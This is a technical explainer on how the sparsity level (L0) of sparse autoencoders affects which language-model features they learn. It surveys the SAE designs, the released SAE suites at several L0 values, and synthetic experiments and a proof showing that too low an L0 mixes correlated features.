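# How the sparsity level of a sparse autoencoder affects which features it finds

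## What an SAE learns and how its sparsity is set

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, train SAEs because raw activations are hard to read, while the entries of a good dictionary often correspond to recognisable concepts. Anyone training an SAE must choose the size of the dictionary, called its width, and the average number of entries used per token, called L0. L0 affects which concepts end up in the dictionary, though most of the literature treats it as a fairly neutral choice about how much error to accept.

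### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation, which typically has hundreds or thousands of entries. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation would be roughly a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. A feature is a concept that the model stores as a direction. SAEs are built on the linear representation hypothesis, though it may not hold everywhere. In some models, for example, the days of the week seem to lie on a circle.

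A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and there are many more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on synthetic data in which few features were active at once. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called superposition, and it would explain why single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. It also suggests a way to recover the features. If only a handful are active on any one token, it may be possible to work out which ones, even though there are far more than d features in total. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried this with an SAE on a one-layer language model and extracted many interpretable features.

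### Encoder, activation function, decoder

Write x for the activation vector, with d entries, and h for the width of the SAE. The SAE computes

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has h rows, and each row produces one score for x. The activation function σ then sets most of those scores to zero, giving a list of h activations, a. The decoder multiplies each activation by its own column of W_dec, then adds the results and the bias b_dec to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x. A dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation, is called a latent. Many papers also call latents "features", which obscures the need for evidence that a latent in the SAE corresponds to a feature the model supposedly has.

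Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. Most recent designs add a small auxiliary term to revive "dead" latents, which have stopped activating. The squared error measures only how closely x̂ matches x, not whether the latents correspond to concepts. Researchers hope that when only a few latents can be active at a time, the model's own features are the most efficient directions to learn.

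### L0 and how each design fixes it

L0 is the average number of latents with a non-zero activation per token. For example, suppose an SAE has three latents whose directions are the axes of a three-dimensional space, no biases, and an encoder that reads off the coordinates. (A real SAE has many more latents than dimensions.) Let a token have the activation x = (3, 2, 1), where the coordinates represent "country", "starts with C" and "noun". With one active latent, the best reconstruction is (3, 0, 0), and the squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. With two, it is (3, 2, 0), and the error is 1. The activation and the latent directions are the same, but the second active latent tells someone reading the active latents that the token starts with C, as well as that it names a country.

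For each token, the TopK activation function keeps a fixed number, k, of the largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so k is the L0. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in 2024, brought this method to language models at OpenAI. The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on the activations of GPT-4.

Earlier SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, set L0 less directly. They use the ReLU function, which zeroes negative scores, and add an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a coefficient λ times the sum of the activations. A larger λ gives a lower L0, but the only way to find out how much lower is to train the SAE. The penalty also depends on the size of the activations, not just their number. In the toy case, with the directions held fixed, λ = 2 makes the best activations (2, 1, 0), because the penalty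 lowers every score by λ/2. Two latents are active, just as with k = 2, but the error is 3 instead of 1. This reduction in the activations is called shrinkage, and it was one reason to look for other designs.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs the score z unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and outputs zero otherwise. Each latent has its own threshold, learned in training. The penalty is now λ times the number of active latents, so activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. At λ = 2, the toy SAE would keep the scores 3 and 2, which reduce the squared error by 9 and 4, and drop the score 1. At λ = 5, it would keep only the 3. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the penalty gives no gradient for training the thresholds.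 Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from scores close to the threshold.

JumpReLU removes the shrinkage, but its L0 is still known only after training. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) say in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that reaching a target L0 takes a compute-heavy sweep over λ, and that the JumpReLU evaluation therefore compared SAEs with significantly different L0s. Their design still sets k directly but applies it to a whole batch, keeping the n × k largest of all the scores for n tokens.

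If a batch contains the first token and a second with activation (1.5, 0.5, 0), and k = 1, TopK must give each token one latent, which leaves errors of 5 and 0.25. BatchTopK keeps the two largest scores in the batch, 3 and 2. Both belong to the first token, so the second gets none, but the total error falls from 5.25 to 3.5. The average L0 is 1 with both methods. BatchTopK only needs the total number of latents in the batch to be a whole number, so k can be a fraction. At k = 1.5, the two tokens would share three latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to compare an L0 of 2 with one of 1.8.

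The number of active latents can vary widely between tokens. In one BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found that some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The counts were lowest on the beginning-of-text marker, where there is little to represent. After training, they replace the batch rule with one global threshold, estimated from the smallest scores kept in a number of batches, so that a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. The finished SAE is then a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent.

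### When two latents count as the same feature

To tell whether L0 changes which features an SAE finds, we need a way to match latents between SAEs. Index numbers don't help because latents come in no particular order. The usual test is the cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Another test is to run both SAEs on the same text and check whether the two latents activate together and in proportion.

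Later work tends to count shared latents the way Paulo and Belrose (2025) did in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal assignment, to pair each latent in the first SAE with exactly one in the second so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of unrelated pairs, and only 42% of latents were shared.

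One-to-one pairing is slow for large dictionaries. A faster method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several latents share that neighbour. The choice of method seems to matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the two and found almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the nearest-neighbour method with the 0.7 threshold. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use one-to-one matching and apply the same threshold to both decoder cosines and activation correlations.

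The 0.7 threshold is less reliable than its popularity suggests. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance in a space of thousands of dimensions but far from identical. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the threshold some support. It took latents one at a time from an SAE of width 1,536 on GPT-2 and added them to one of width 768. Latents whose highest cosine with the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, which suggests they carried new information, while those above 0.7 tended to make it worse by representing the same thing twice. The paper settled on 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, so a match rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

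Decoder direction and activation can also disagree about whether two latents match. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but perfectly proportional activations, even when both SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly. They also analyse an idealised case in which one latent splits into several that keep its direction and divide its inputs among them. Each fragment has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original, but its activation similarity is the square root of its share of the original's mean squared activation. Two equal halves therefore score 0.71 each, and three equal thirds score 0.58. At a threshold of 0.7, the halves would match the original on both measures, but the thirds would match only on direction.

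A matching rule lets researchers vary a setting and see which features persist. They first did this systematically with width. Leask and colleagues compared eight GPT-2 SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304, and Peng and colleagues used widths from 512 to 131,072. Researchers can study L0 in the same way by holding the language model, layer, training data and width fixed, changing only how many latents may be active, and checking which latents still have a counterpart. In practice, width and L0 often change together. Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew in the main experiment, though they repeated it with k fixed at 128. Comparisons across L0 values also need a baseline, because two SAEs with the same width and L0 can share as little as 42% of their latents. A 50% match rate between two L0 values is therefore not, by itself, evidence that L0 had an effect.

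### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers repeatedly describe three ways that latents can differ from the features one would expect. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one general latent, usually as the SAE gets wider. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) that split, in a larger SAE, into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Splitting doesn't necessarily do much harm, because someone who finds all the narrower latents can recombine them.

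Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope latent that fires on tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A latent specific to that word fires instead and also contributes the "starts with S" direction. Pressure towards a low L0 favours this because one latent is active instead of two.

In feature hedging, an SAE mixes parts of correlated features into one latent to reduce reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) described this in SAEs with too few latents for the features in the data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extended the idea to SAEs with too few active latents. In the toy case with k = 1, tilting the "country" latent towards "starts with C" until it points along (3, 2, 0) cuts the error on the first token from 5 to 1, but the latent no longer stands for either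 concept.

### The sparsity-reconstruction curve

A higher L0 nearly always lowers the error, so a single error figure is of little use for judging whether one SAE design is better than another. Researchers usually train each design at several L0 values and plot error against L0. Gao and colleagues did this at a width of 32,768, dividing the squared error by that of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. TopK had a lower error than ReLU at the same L0, and its curve was close to that of Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same method on Gemma 2 9B to argue for JumpReLU. Comparing whole curves also works for designs that cannot be set to an exact L0.

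Gao and colleagues point out that a better curve doesn't guarantee more useful features. An infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. They therefore tested separately whether the features were useful for interpretability. Still, ranking designs by their curves became standard practice. Few researchers doubt that L0 can be too high, since the latents then become dense and hard to interpret. But ranking designs this way implies that below that point, any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other, and that the choice only trades reconstruction error against sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject that assumption, based on synthetic data in which the correct features are known.

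## Released SAEs that come in several sparsity levels

Training a set of SAEs that differ only in L0 takes a lot of compute on a large language model, so most people use SAEs that companies and research groups have published. Many releases offer only one L0 per layer, which makes them unsuitable for comparing sparsity levels. Llama Scope, for example, has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) leaves it out of the experiments on L0 because it has one L0 and two widths for each layer.

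### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope offers most of its SAEs at several L0 values. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for three layers of the 27B model. In the two smaller models, each layer has SAEs at three sites: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the block that processes each token separately), and the residual stream (the running total that both blocks add to). The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting every variant.

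The team made the variants by training SAEs of the same width with different values of the penalty coefficient λ. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk so that they could train with a new λ without rerunning the language model. The whole project used over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Each folder name in the release gives the SAE's average L0 after training. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at width 1M (about a million latents), Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository has six SAEs, with L0s of 19, 26, 58, 73, 107 and 207. The L0s are 17, 30, 56, 107 and 208 at layer 6 and width 65k, and 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304 at layer 2 and width 16k. They are unevenly spaced because the team chose the sparsity coefficient λ rather than L0 itself.

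Gemma Scope is better suited to comparing SAEs across L0 than across width. Lieberum and colleagues trained the 16k SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the 1M SAEs on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion, so wider SAEs were often trained on more text. SAEs of the same width were trained on the same amount of text at every L0, but not necessarily on the same data in the same order, because training runs shared a data server and some ran faster than others.

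### The "canonical" variants

Many users never choose between the variants. The quick-start example in SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading SAEs, loads a variant called "canonical" for layer 12 at width 16k. Google's repository once had folders with the same name beside the numbered ones, but Google deleted them.

It is hard to find out how the canonical variants were chosen. The quick-start page gives no rule. The changelog, as copied on the *Sae-lens* page of the software-security firm Safety, has only the line "add canonical saes" for the version that introduced them. One clue comes from Gemma Scope's transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. A user who compared the transcoders across layers noticed that the canonical ones were those with the lowest L0, though the same may not be true of the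 SAEs.

Someone who loads only the canonical SAE can't check whether a latent also appears at another L0, or whether a concept that seems to be missing has its own latent there. They may not know which L0 they are using, since the identifier doesn't include it. For example, *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) measures bias with canonical SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and its table of settings lists each SAE's layer, width and identifier but not its L0.

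Taking one variant per layer also confounds depth with L0. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the L0 of every Gemma Scope SAE it uses. For the 16k MLP SAEs on the 42-layer Gemma model, L0 ranges from 32 to 73 and can differ sharply between neighbouring layers. Layers 22 to 25, for example, have L0s of 34, 73, 32 and 72. If layers 23 and 24 seem to contain different kinds of features, the difference in L0 could be the reason. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reduces the problem by choosing, at each layer, the SAE whose L0 is closest to a common target.

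The transcoders' L0s vary much more across layers. In *Variation of average L0 across layers*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, sjgerstner listed the lowest available L0 for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The values lie between 49 and 95 up to layer 10. They drop from 88 at layer 10 to 5 at layer 11, then climb slowly to 41 at the last layer. Other pages confirm two of the entries. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* repository has L0s of 95, 176 and 329 at layer 6, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, uses the transcoder with an L0 of 88 at layer 4.

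Someone replied in the thread that the drop came partly from differences between the layers and partly from changes in the range of λ, which they said were documented in the technical report. When sjgerstner asked where, the answer was a quoted sentence about a separate set of SAEs with many widths, so the cause remains unclear. Normalisation may have contributed. For SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues scaled the activations at each site to the same average size, so that a given λ would have a similar effect everywhere. For transcoders, they scaled both input and output by the size of the input. A layer with a small MLP output would then have less error to remove, and the same λ would leave it with fewer active latents. This is a guess, and checking it would require the λ for each transcoder and the size of each layer's output.

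### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) came out in December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This time the developers set targets for L0. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replaced the penalty used in the first release with

λ · (2 / L*) · (L0 − L*)²

where L* is the target. The old penalty always favours using fewer latents, while the new one is zero at the target and grows in both directions. With a target of 50, for example, an L0 of 40 and an L0 of 60 both incur a penalty of 4λ, and an L0 of 100 incurs 100λ.

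Every layer and site has SAEs with widths of 16k and 256k and L0 targets of 10 and 100. Four layers in each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a fuller set, with widths of 16k, 64k and 256k (plus 1M for the residual stream) and L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. At these layers, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with extra random seeds for only one combination of width and L0. Every SAE also has a version for the instruction-tuned model.

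The published labels are less precise than the L0 targets. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, "small" means an L0 of 10–20, "medium" 30–60 and "big" 90–150. The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* uses "large" instead of "big" and gives its range as 60–150. Each SAE comes with a configuration file that lists its exact L0, which is a better basis for comparison than the labels.

Google DeepMind recommends medium L0 and, as a first choice, the 256k width for most purposes, such as finding features linked to a behaviour or steering a model. (The announcement calls this width 262k because the exact number is 262,144.) For tracing circuits (chains of latents that influence one another across layers), it recommends the transcoders trained on every layer and says users may prefer the 16k width to save computation.

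The developers say little in favour of medium L0 except that it should suit most people, and they suggest browsing Neuronpedia to see what kinds of features each variant finds. Their measurements don't clearly favour it. On Gemma 3 1B, a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores, which alone would favour the large-L0 variants. "Medium" is best read as a practical default, not as an estimate of how many features are active in Gemma 3.

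The two Gemma Scope releases used different training methods, so we can learn little about the effect of L0 by comparing them, even at equal L0 values. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire very often, and an aggressive version removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also used a Matryoshka loss, which makes smaller portions of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on their own and is meant to reduce absorption. Both changes could affect which features appear.

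Gemma Scope 2's variants make it easy to repeat an analysis at another L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether automatically written descriptions of latents stay accurate across languages, scripts and rewordings. Its main analysis uses SAEs with a width of 16k and an L0 between 10 and 20. On Gemma 3 27B, its conclusions held when the L0 was changed and, separately, when the width was changed. Repeating an analysis at another L0 can show that a conclusion doesn't depend on one L0, even if the individual latents change.

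### SAEBench and the Qwen suites

*SAEBench* (2025) introduced a set of tests for SAEs and a collection of SAEs to run them on. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 of these SAEs: seven designs, each at three widths and six L0 levels, for two language models. The designs include ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, so researchers can check whether an effect of L0 appears in all of them or only one. Gemma Scope doesn't allow this comparison, because all of its SAEs use JumpReLU. But SAEBench covers only layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

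Comparisons between JumpReLU and other designs at equal L0 are still approximate. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) trains a new design at k = 40, 80, 160 and 320 and pairs each SAE with the JumpReLU one closest in average L0. An SAE with k = 160 has no close match where Gemma Scope has variants with an average L0 of 107 and 207 but none in between.

Two suites from 2026 cover Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has TopK SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven models. Five are dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Each dense model's SAEs have a single width and either k = 50 or k = 100, so comparing them isolates the effect of L0, though only over a narrow range. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Their SAEs have either 32k latents with k = 50 or 128k latents with k = 100, so the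 effect of L0 can't be separated from that of width.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe JumpReLU SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. For the 1.7B model, they trained SAEs with widths of 16k and 65k, each with L0 targets of 80 and 160, on all layers and at three sites. The effects of width and sparsity can therefore be studied separately. The weights were not yet public when the paper appeared in June 2026, but He and colleagues promised to release them within months.

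| Release | Models | Widths | L0 values | Repeated seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | 16k to 1M, depending on layer | Results of a λ sweep, e.g. 19 to 207 | None described |
| Gemma Scope 2, all layers | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16k, 256k | Targets of 10, 100 | None described |
| Gemma Scope 2, four layers per model | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16k, 64k, 256k; 1M for residual stream | Targets of 10, 50, 150 | For one width–L0 pair |
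| SAEBench | Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B | 4k, 16k, 65k | Six levels per design | None described |
| Qwen-Scope, dense | Five Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | One per model: 32k, 64k or 80k | k = 50, 100 | None described |
| Qwen-Scope, mixture-of-experts | Two Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32k, 128k | k = 50 at 32k; k = 100 at 128k | None described |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 16k, 65k | Targets of 80, 160 | None described |

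### Most released SAEs have an L0 below 100

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed the SAEs on Neuronpedia that are also in SAELens with a reported L0. Most had an L0 below 100. They estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is around 200–250, so they conclude that most open-source SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

The count is useful because it shows which L0 values people encounter when they browse or download SAEs. But the conclusion needs more support, because the survey combines SAEs from different models, layers and widths, while the estimate is for one layer of one model. A release with an SAE for every layer also counts many times, so the histogram partly reflects a few developers' choices.

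Developers have mostly stayed in the same range since the August 2025 survey. The recommended L0 for Gemma Scope 2 is 30–60, and Qwen-Scope's highest L0 is 100. None of the L0 targets in Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope or the suite from He and colleagues reaches 200. If the correct L0 for these newer models is also above 200, users can't discover this by comparing the released variants. The original Gemma Scope is better in this respect because the three folders described above include variants at 207, 208 and 304.

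### The L0 on the label depends on the text and the model

The L0 published with an SAE is an average over the developers' evaluation text, and it can differ on other text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports L0s measured on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, the Gemma Scope SAEs labelled 36, 56, 70 and 107 had L0s of 38.3, 60.9, 76.1 and 118.4, which are close to their labels and in the same order. The difference was proportionally larger for the "small" SAE at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B, which had an L0 of 20.2, about twice its nominal target of 10.

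Switching to a different version of the language model can change L0 more. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi took a Gemma Scope SAE trained on the base Gemma 2 9B, with a labelled L0 of 68, and ran it on the instruction-tuned version. The first token activated 5,245 latents, and most of the others activated between 70 and 140. Google replied that instruction-tuned models generally have larger activations, so more scores pass the fixed thresholds. The first token was probably the beginning-of-text marker, which Lieberum and colleagues had excluded from training. Anyone comparing L0 values should therefore measure them on the text and model they are using, leaving out such markers.

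### Separating the effect of L0 from the effect of the seed

The biggest weakness of these suites is that they rarely repeat a run with a different seed, so comparisons across L0 have no baseline. Suppose 35% of the latents in an SAE with an L0 of 50 have a match in an SAE with an L0 of 150. If two SAEs with an L0 of 50 but different seeds share 42% of their latents, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the difference in L0 accounts for only 7 percentage points of the mismatch. If the two seeds share 80%, it accounts for 45 points.

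A good comparison would have at least two seeds at each L0, since the agreement between seeds may itself depend on L0. Gemma Scope 2 comes closest, but it has extra seeds for only one combination of width and L0, so a comparison between two L0s would have a seed baseline for only one of them. The instruction-tuned SAEs can't serve as extra seeds because McDougall and colleagues started training them from the finished base-model SAEs. The two versions would probably share many latents even if SAEs trained from scratch did not.

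Some questions need no seed baseline. For example, if a concept has a clear latent at every L0 from 19 to 207, finding it doesn't depend on a particular L0. But when a latent appears at one L0 and not at another, training SAEs with more seeds can establish only that L0 is responsible, not which SAE is closer to the features the model uses, because nobody has a list of those features for Gemma or Qwen.

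## How too low an L0 merges correlated features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the effect of L0 using synthetic data, for which they chose the feature directions, how often each feature was active and which features tended to occur together. Each input was the sum of its active features. With such data, one can compare a trained SAE with the correct dictionary, and its L0 with the true L0, the average number of features active per input. Most of the SAEs were BatchTopK and had one latent per feature.

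### Five features, two active at a time

The smallest model has five features, f0 to f4, at right angles to one another in a 20-dimensional space. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. In one version, f0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other features, and those four are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8, which leaves about one active feature in ten without an active latent. They started it at the correct dictionary to rule out an unlucky starting point as the cause of a bad result, but training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for f1 to f4 each took on a positive component of f0, but no component of the other three features. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, the same latents took on a negative component of f0.

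If f0 and f1 are positively correlated, f0 is often active when f1 is, so a latent for f1 that includes some of f0's direction will reproduce part of f0 on inputs where f0's own latent can't fire. It also adds a little of f0 where f0 is absent, but squared error penalises one large miss more than several small ones. The explanation for negatively correlated features depends on the decoder bias, which is discussed below.

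Negative mixing could be very common in language models, since most pairs of concepts have little to do with each other. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who give this example, suspect that such mixing helps explain why steering with SAEs often gives disappointing results. Steering means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A mixed latent would affect several features at once, and the negative of a feature direction may not correspond to any concept. They did no steering experiments to test this.

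In further runs with an L0 of 1.8, they varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. The mixing had the same sign as the correlation, grew with its strength, and was absent when the correlation was zero. With the correlation fixed, lowering L0 from 2 to 1.7 steadily increased the mixing. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features at all. The pattern was the same, though noisier, when the feature directions overlapped slightly, as they would in superposition. That test used an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 did too much damage.

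These results show that a small shortfall in L0 can corrupt a dictionary. We can't infer from them how large a shortfall matters in a language model, where most features are active on far fewer than 40% of tokens.

### Fifty features, eleven active at a time

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions. The chance that a feature is active falls from 0.345 for the first to 0.05 for the last, and each feature is randomly correlated with many others. An SAE set to the true L0 of 11 again learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.

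To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a ground-truth SAE, with the true features as its encoder and decoder directions and all biases at zero. They gave it the same L0 of 5 as the trained SAE and ran both on 100,000 new inputs. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE, so the training objective favours the wrong dictionary.

The ground-truth SAE has high error because it reproduces five of about eleven active features perfectly but omits the other six, each of which adds the square of its magnitude to the error. Each latent in the trained SAE carries parts of several features, so five latents can partly reconstruct all eleven.

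Most of the gap in error between the two SAEs must come from the mixed latents. The trained SAE also has a decoder bias, which the ground-truth SAE lacks, and a bias could make up for the average of what the ground-truth SAE leaves out. But a rough calculation, which treats the features as independent with magnitudes near 1, suggests that the best bias would lower the ground-truth SAE's error only to a little over 4.

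### Why the sparsity-reconstruction curve is misleading

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the comparison at many L0 values and plotted a curve for each kind of SAE. The trained SAEs had a lower error than the ground-truth SAE at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents barely resembled any feature. A training method that always found the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than existing methods at these L0 values, and researchers would probably reject it.

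This undermines the usual assumption that a lower error at the same L0 means a better SAE. Below the true L0, part of any improvement may come from exploiting correlations between features more fully. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so we can't tell which part of a published curve of error against L0 to trust.

The ground-truth SAE is artificial, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curve would misrank designs that people actually train. A larger synthetic test provides evidence that it can. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and a true L0 of 34. They trained five designs with 4,096 latents each at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed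 the data best but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite poor reconstruction. When the correlations were stronger, the SAEs explained more of the variance in the data but their latents became slightly worse at detecting the true features, as we'd expect if SAEs lower their error by mixing correlated features. But the SAEs also had far fewer latents than the data had features, so low L0 can't be the only cause.

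Reconstruction can be a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features, even when there are no correlations to exploit. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic features that were active independently of one another and set the SAEs' hyperparameters to match the data. Three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. This casts doubt on the idea, which the 50-feature model might suggest, that an SAE will find the right features once its L0 is correct.

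### Starting too low does lasting damage

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether an SAE can train at a low L0, which takes less compute, and still learn the correct features when L0 is raised later. They trained two SAEs on the 50-feature model, where the correct L0 is 11. One SAE's L0 started at 2 and rose steadily to 11 over 25,000 training steps, while the other's started at 20 and fell to 11 over the same period. Both then trained for 5,000 more steps at 11. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features. The one that started at 2 recovered only partly, and many of its latents were still wrong.

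They think the mixed latents are a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists. Their reason is that training favours mixed latents over the correct ones when L0 is too low, while nothing similar happens when it is too high. This explains how the mixed latents arise but not why they persist. At an L0 of 11, the correct dictionary has the lower error, so something must prevent training from reaching it. The mixed latents might be a true local minimum, or progress might just be too slow to reach the correct dictionary in 5,000 steps.

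It seems safer to start training with L0 above its intended value and then lower it. A sparsity penalty that increases gradually from zero may already do this, since L0 starts high and falls as the penalty grows. With TopK and BatchTopK, k has to be lowered on purpose.

### A proof with two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that mixing features can lower squared error. In a simple case, there are two perpendicular features of length 1, f1 and f2, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The SAE has no biases, and its encoder is tied, meaning it uses the same directions as the decoder. A latent with unit direction u then reconstructs x as (u·x)u, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (u·x)².

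Let P1 be the probability that f1 is active alone, P2 the probability that f2 is active alone, and P12 the probability that both are active. The proof keeps the second latent at f2 and lets the first be a mixture:

u1 = (αf1 + (1 − α)f2) / √D, where D = α² + (1 − α)²

At α = 1, the first latent is exactly f1 and the dictionary is correct. Suppose both features have magnitude 1 whenever they are active. If f1 is active alone, u1·x is α/√D, so the error is 1 − α²/D = (1 − α)²/D. If f2 is active alone, the second latent reproduces it perfectly. If both are active, u1·x is 1/√D and ‖x‖² is 2, so the error is 2 − 1/D, which simplifies to (1 − 2α)²/D. The expected loss is therefore

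[P1(1 − α)² + P12(1 − 2α)²] / D

In their numerical example, P1 and P12 are both 0.4, P2 is zero, and neither feature is active on the remaining 20% of inputs. With the correct dictionary, the SAE reproduces f1 perfectly when only f1 is active but misses one of the two features when both are active, so the loss is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. At α = 0.6, D is 0.52. The error is 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.308 when only f1 is active and 0.04/0.52 ≈ 0.077 when both are, so the loss is 0.4 × (0.308 + 0.077) ≈ 0.154. The lowest loss for any α is about 0.153, at α ≈ 0.62.

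In general, the best angle θ between u1 and f1 satisfies tan 2θ = 2P12/P1. This angle is about 32 degrees in the example and much smaller when the features rarely occur together, but it is zero only if they never do.

The example has a weakness, because the SAE uses only one of its two latents. The proof holds the second latent fixed at f2, which never occurs alone here. When both features are active, the second latent's score is 1 and the mixed latent's is about 1.39, so the SAE always selects the mixed latent.

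If the second latent is free to move, the SAE can reach zero loss by setting the first latent to f1 and the second to (f1 + f2)/√2. When f1 is active alone, the first latent has the higher score and reproduces it exactly. When both features are active, the second latent has a score of √2, and √2 times its direction is f1 + f2. So the best dictionary has one latent for f1 and one for the combination, instead of a blurred version of f1.

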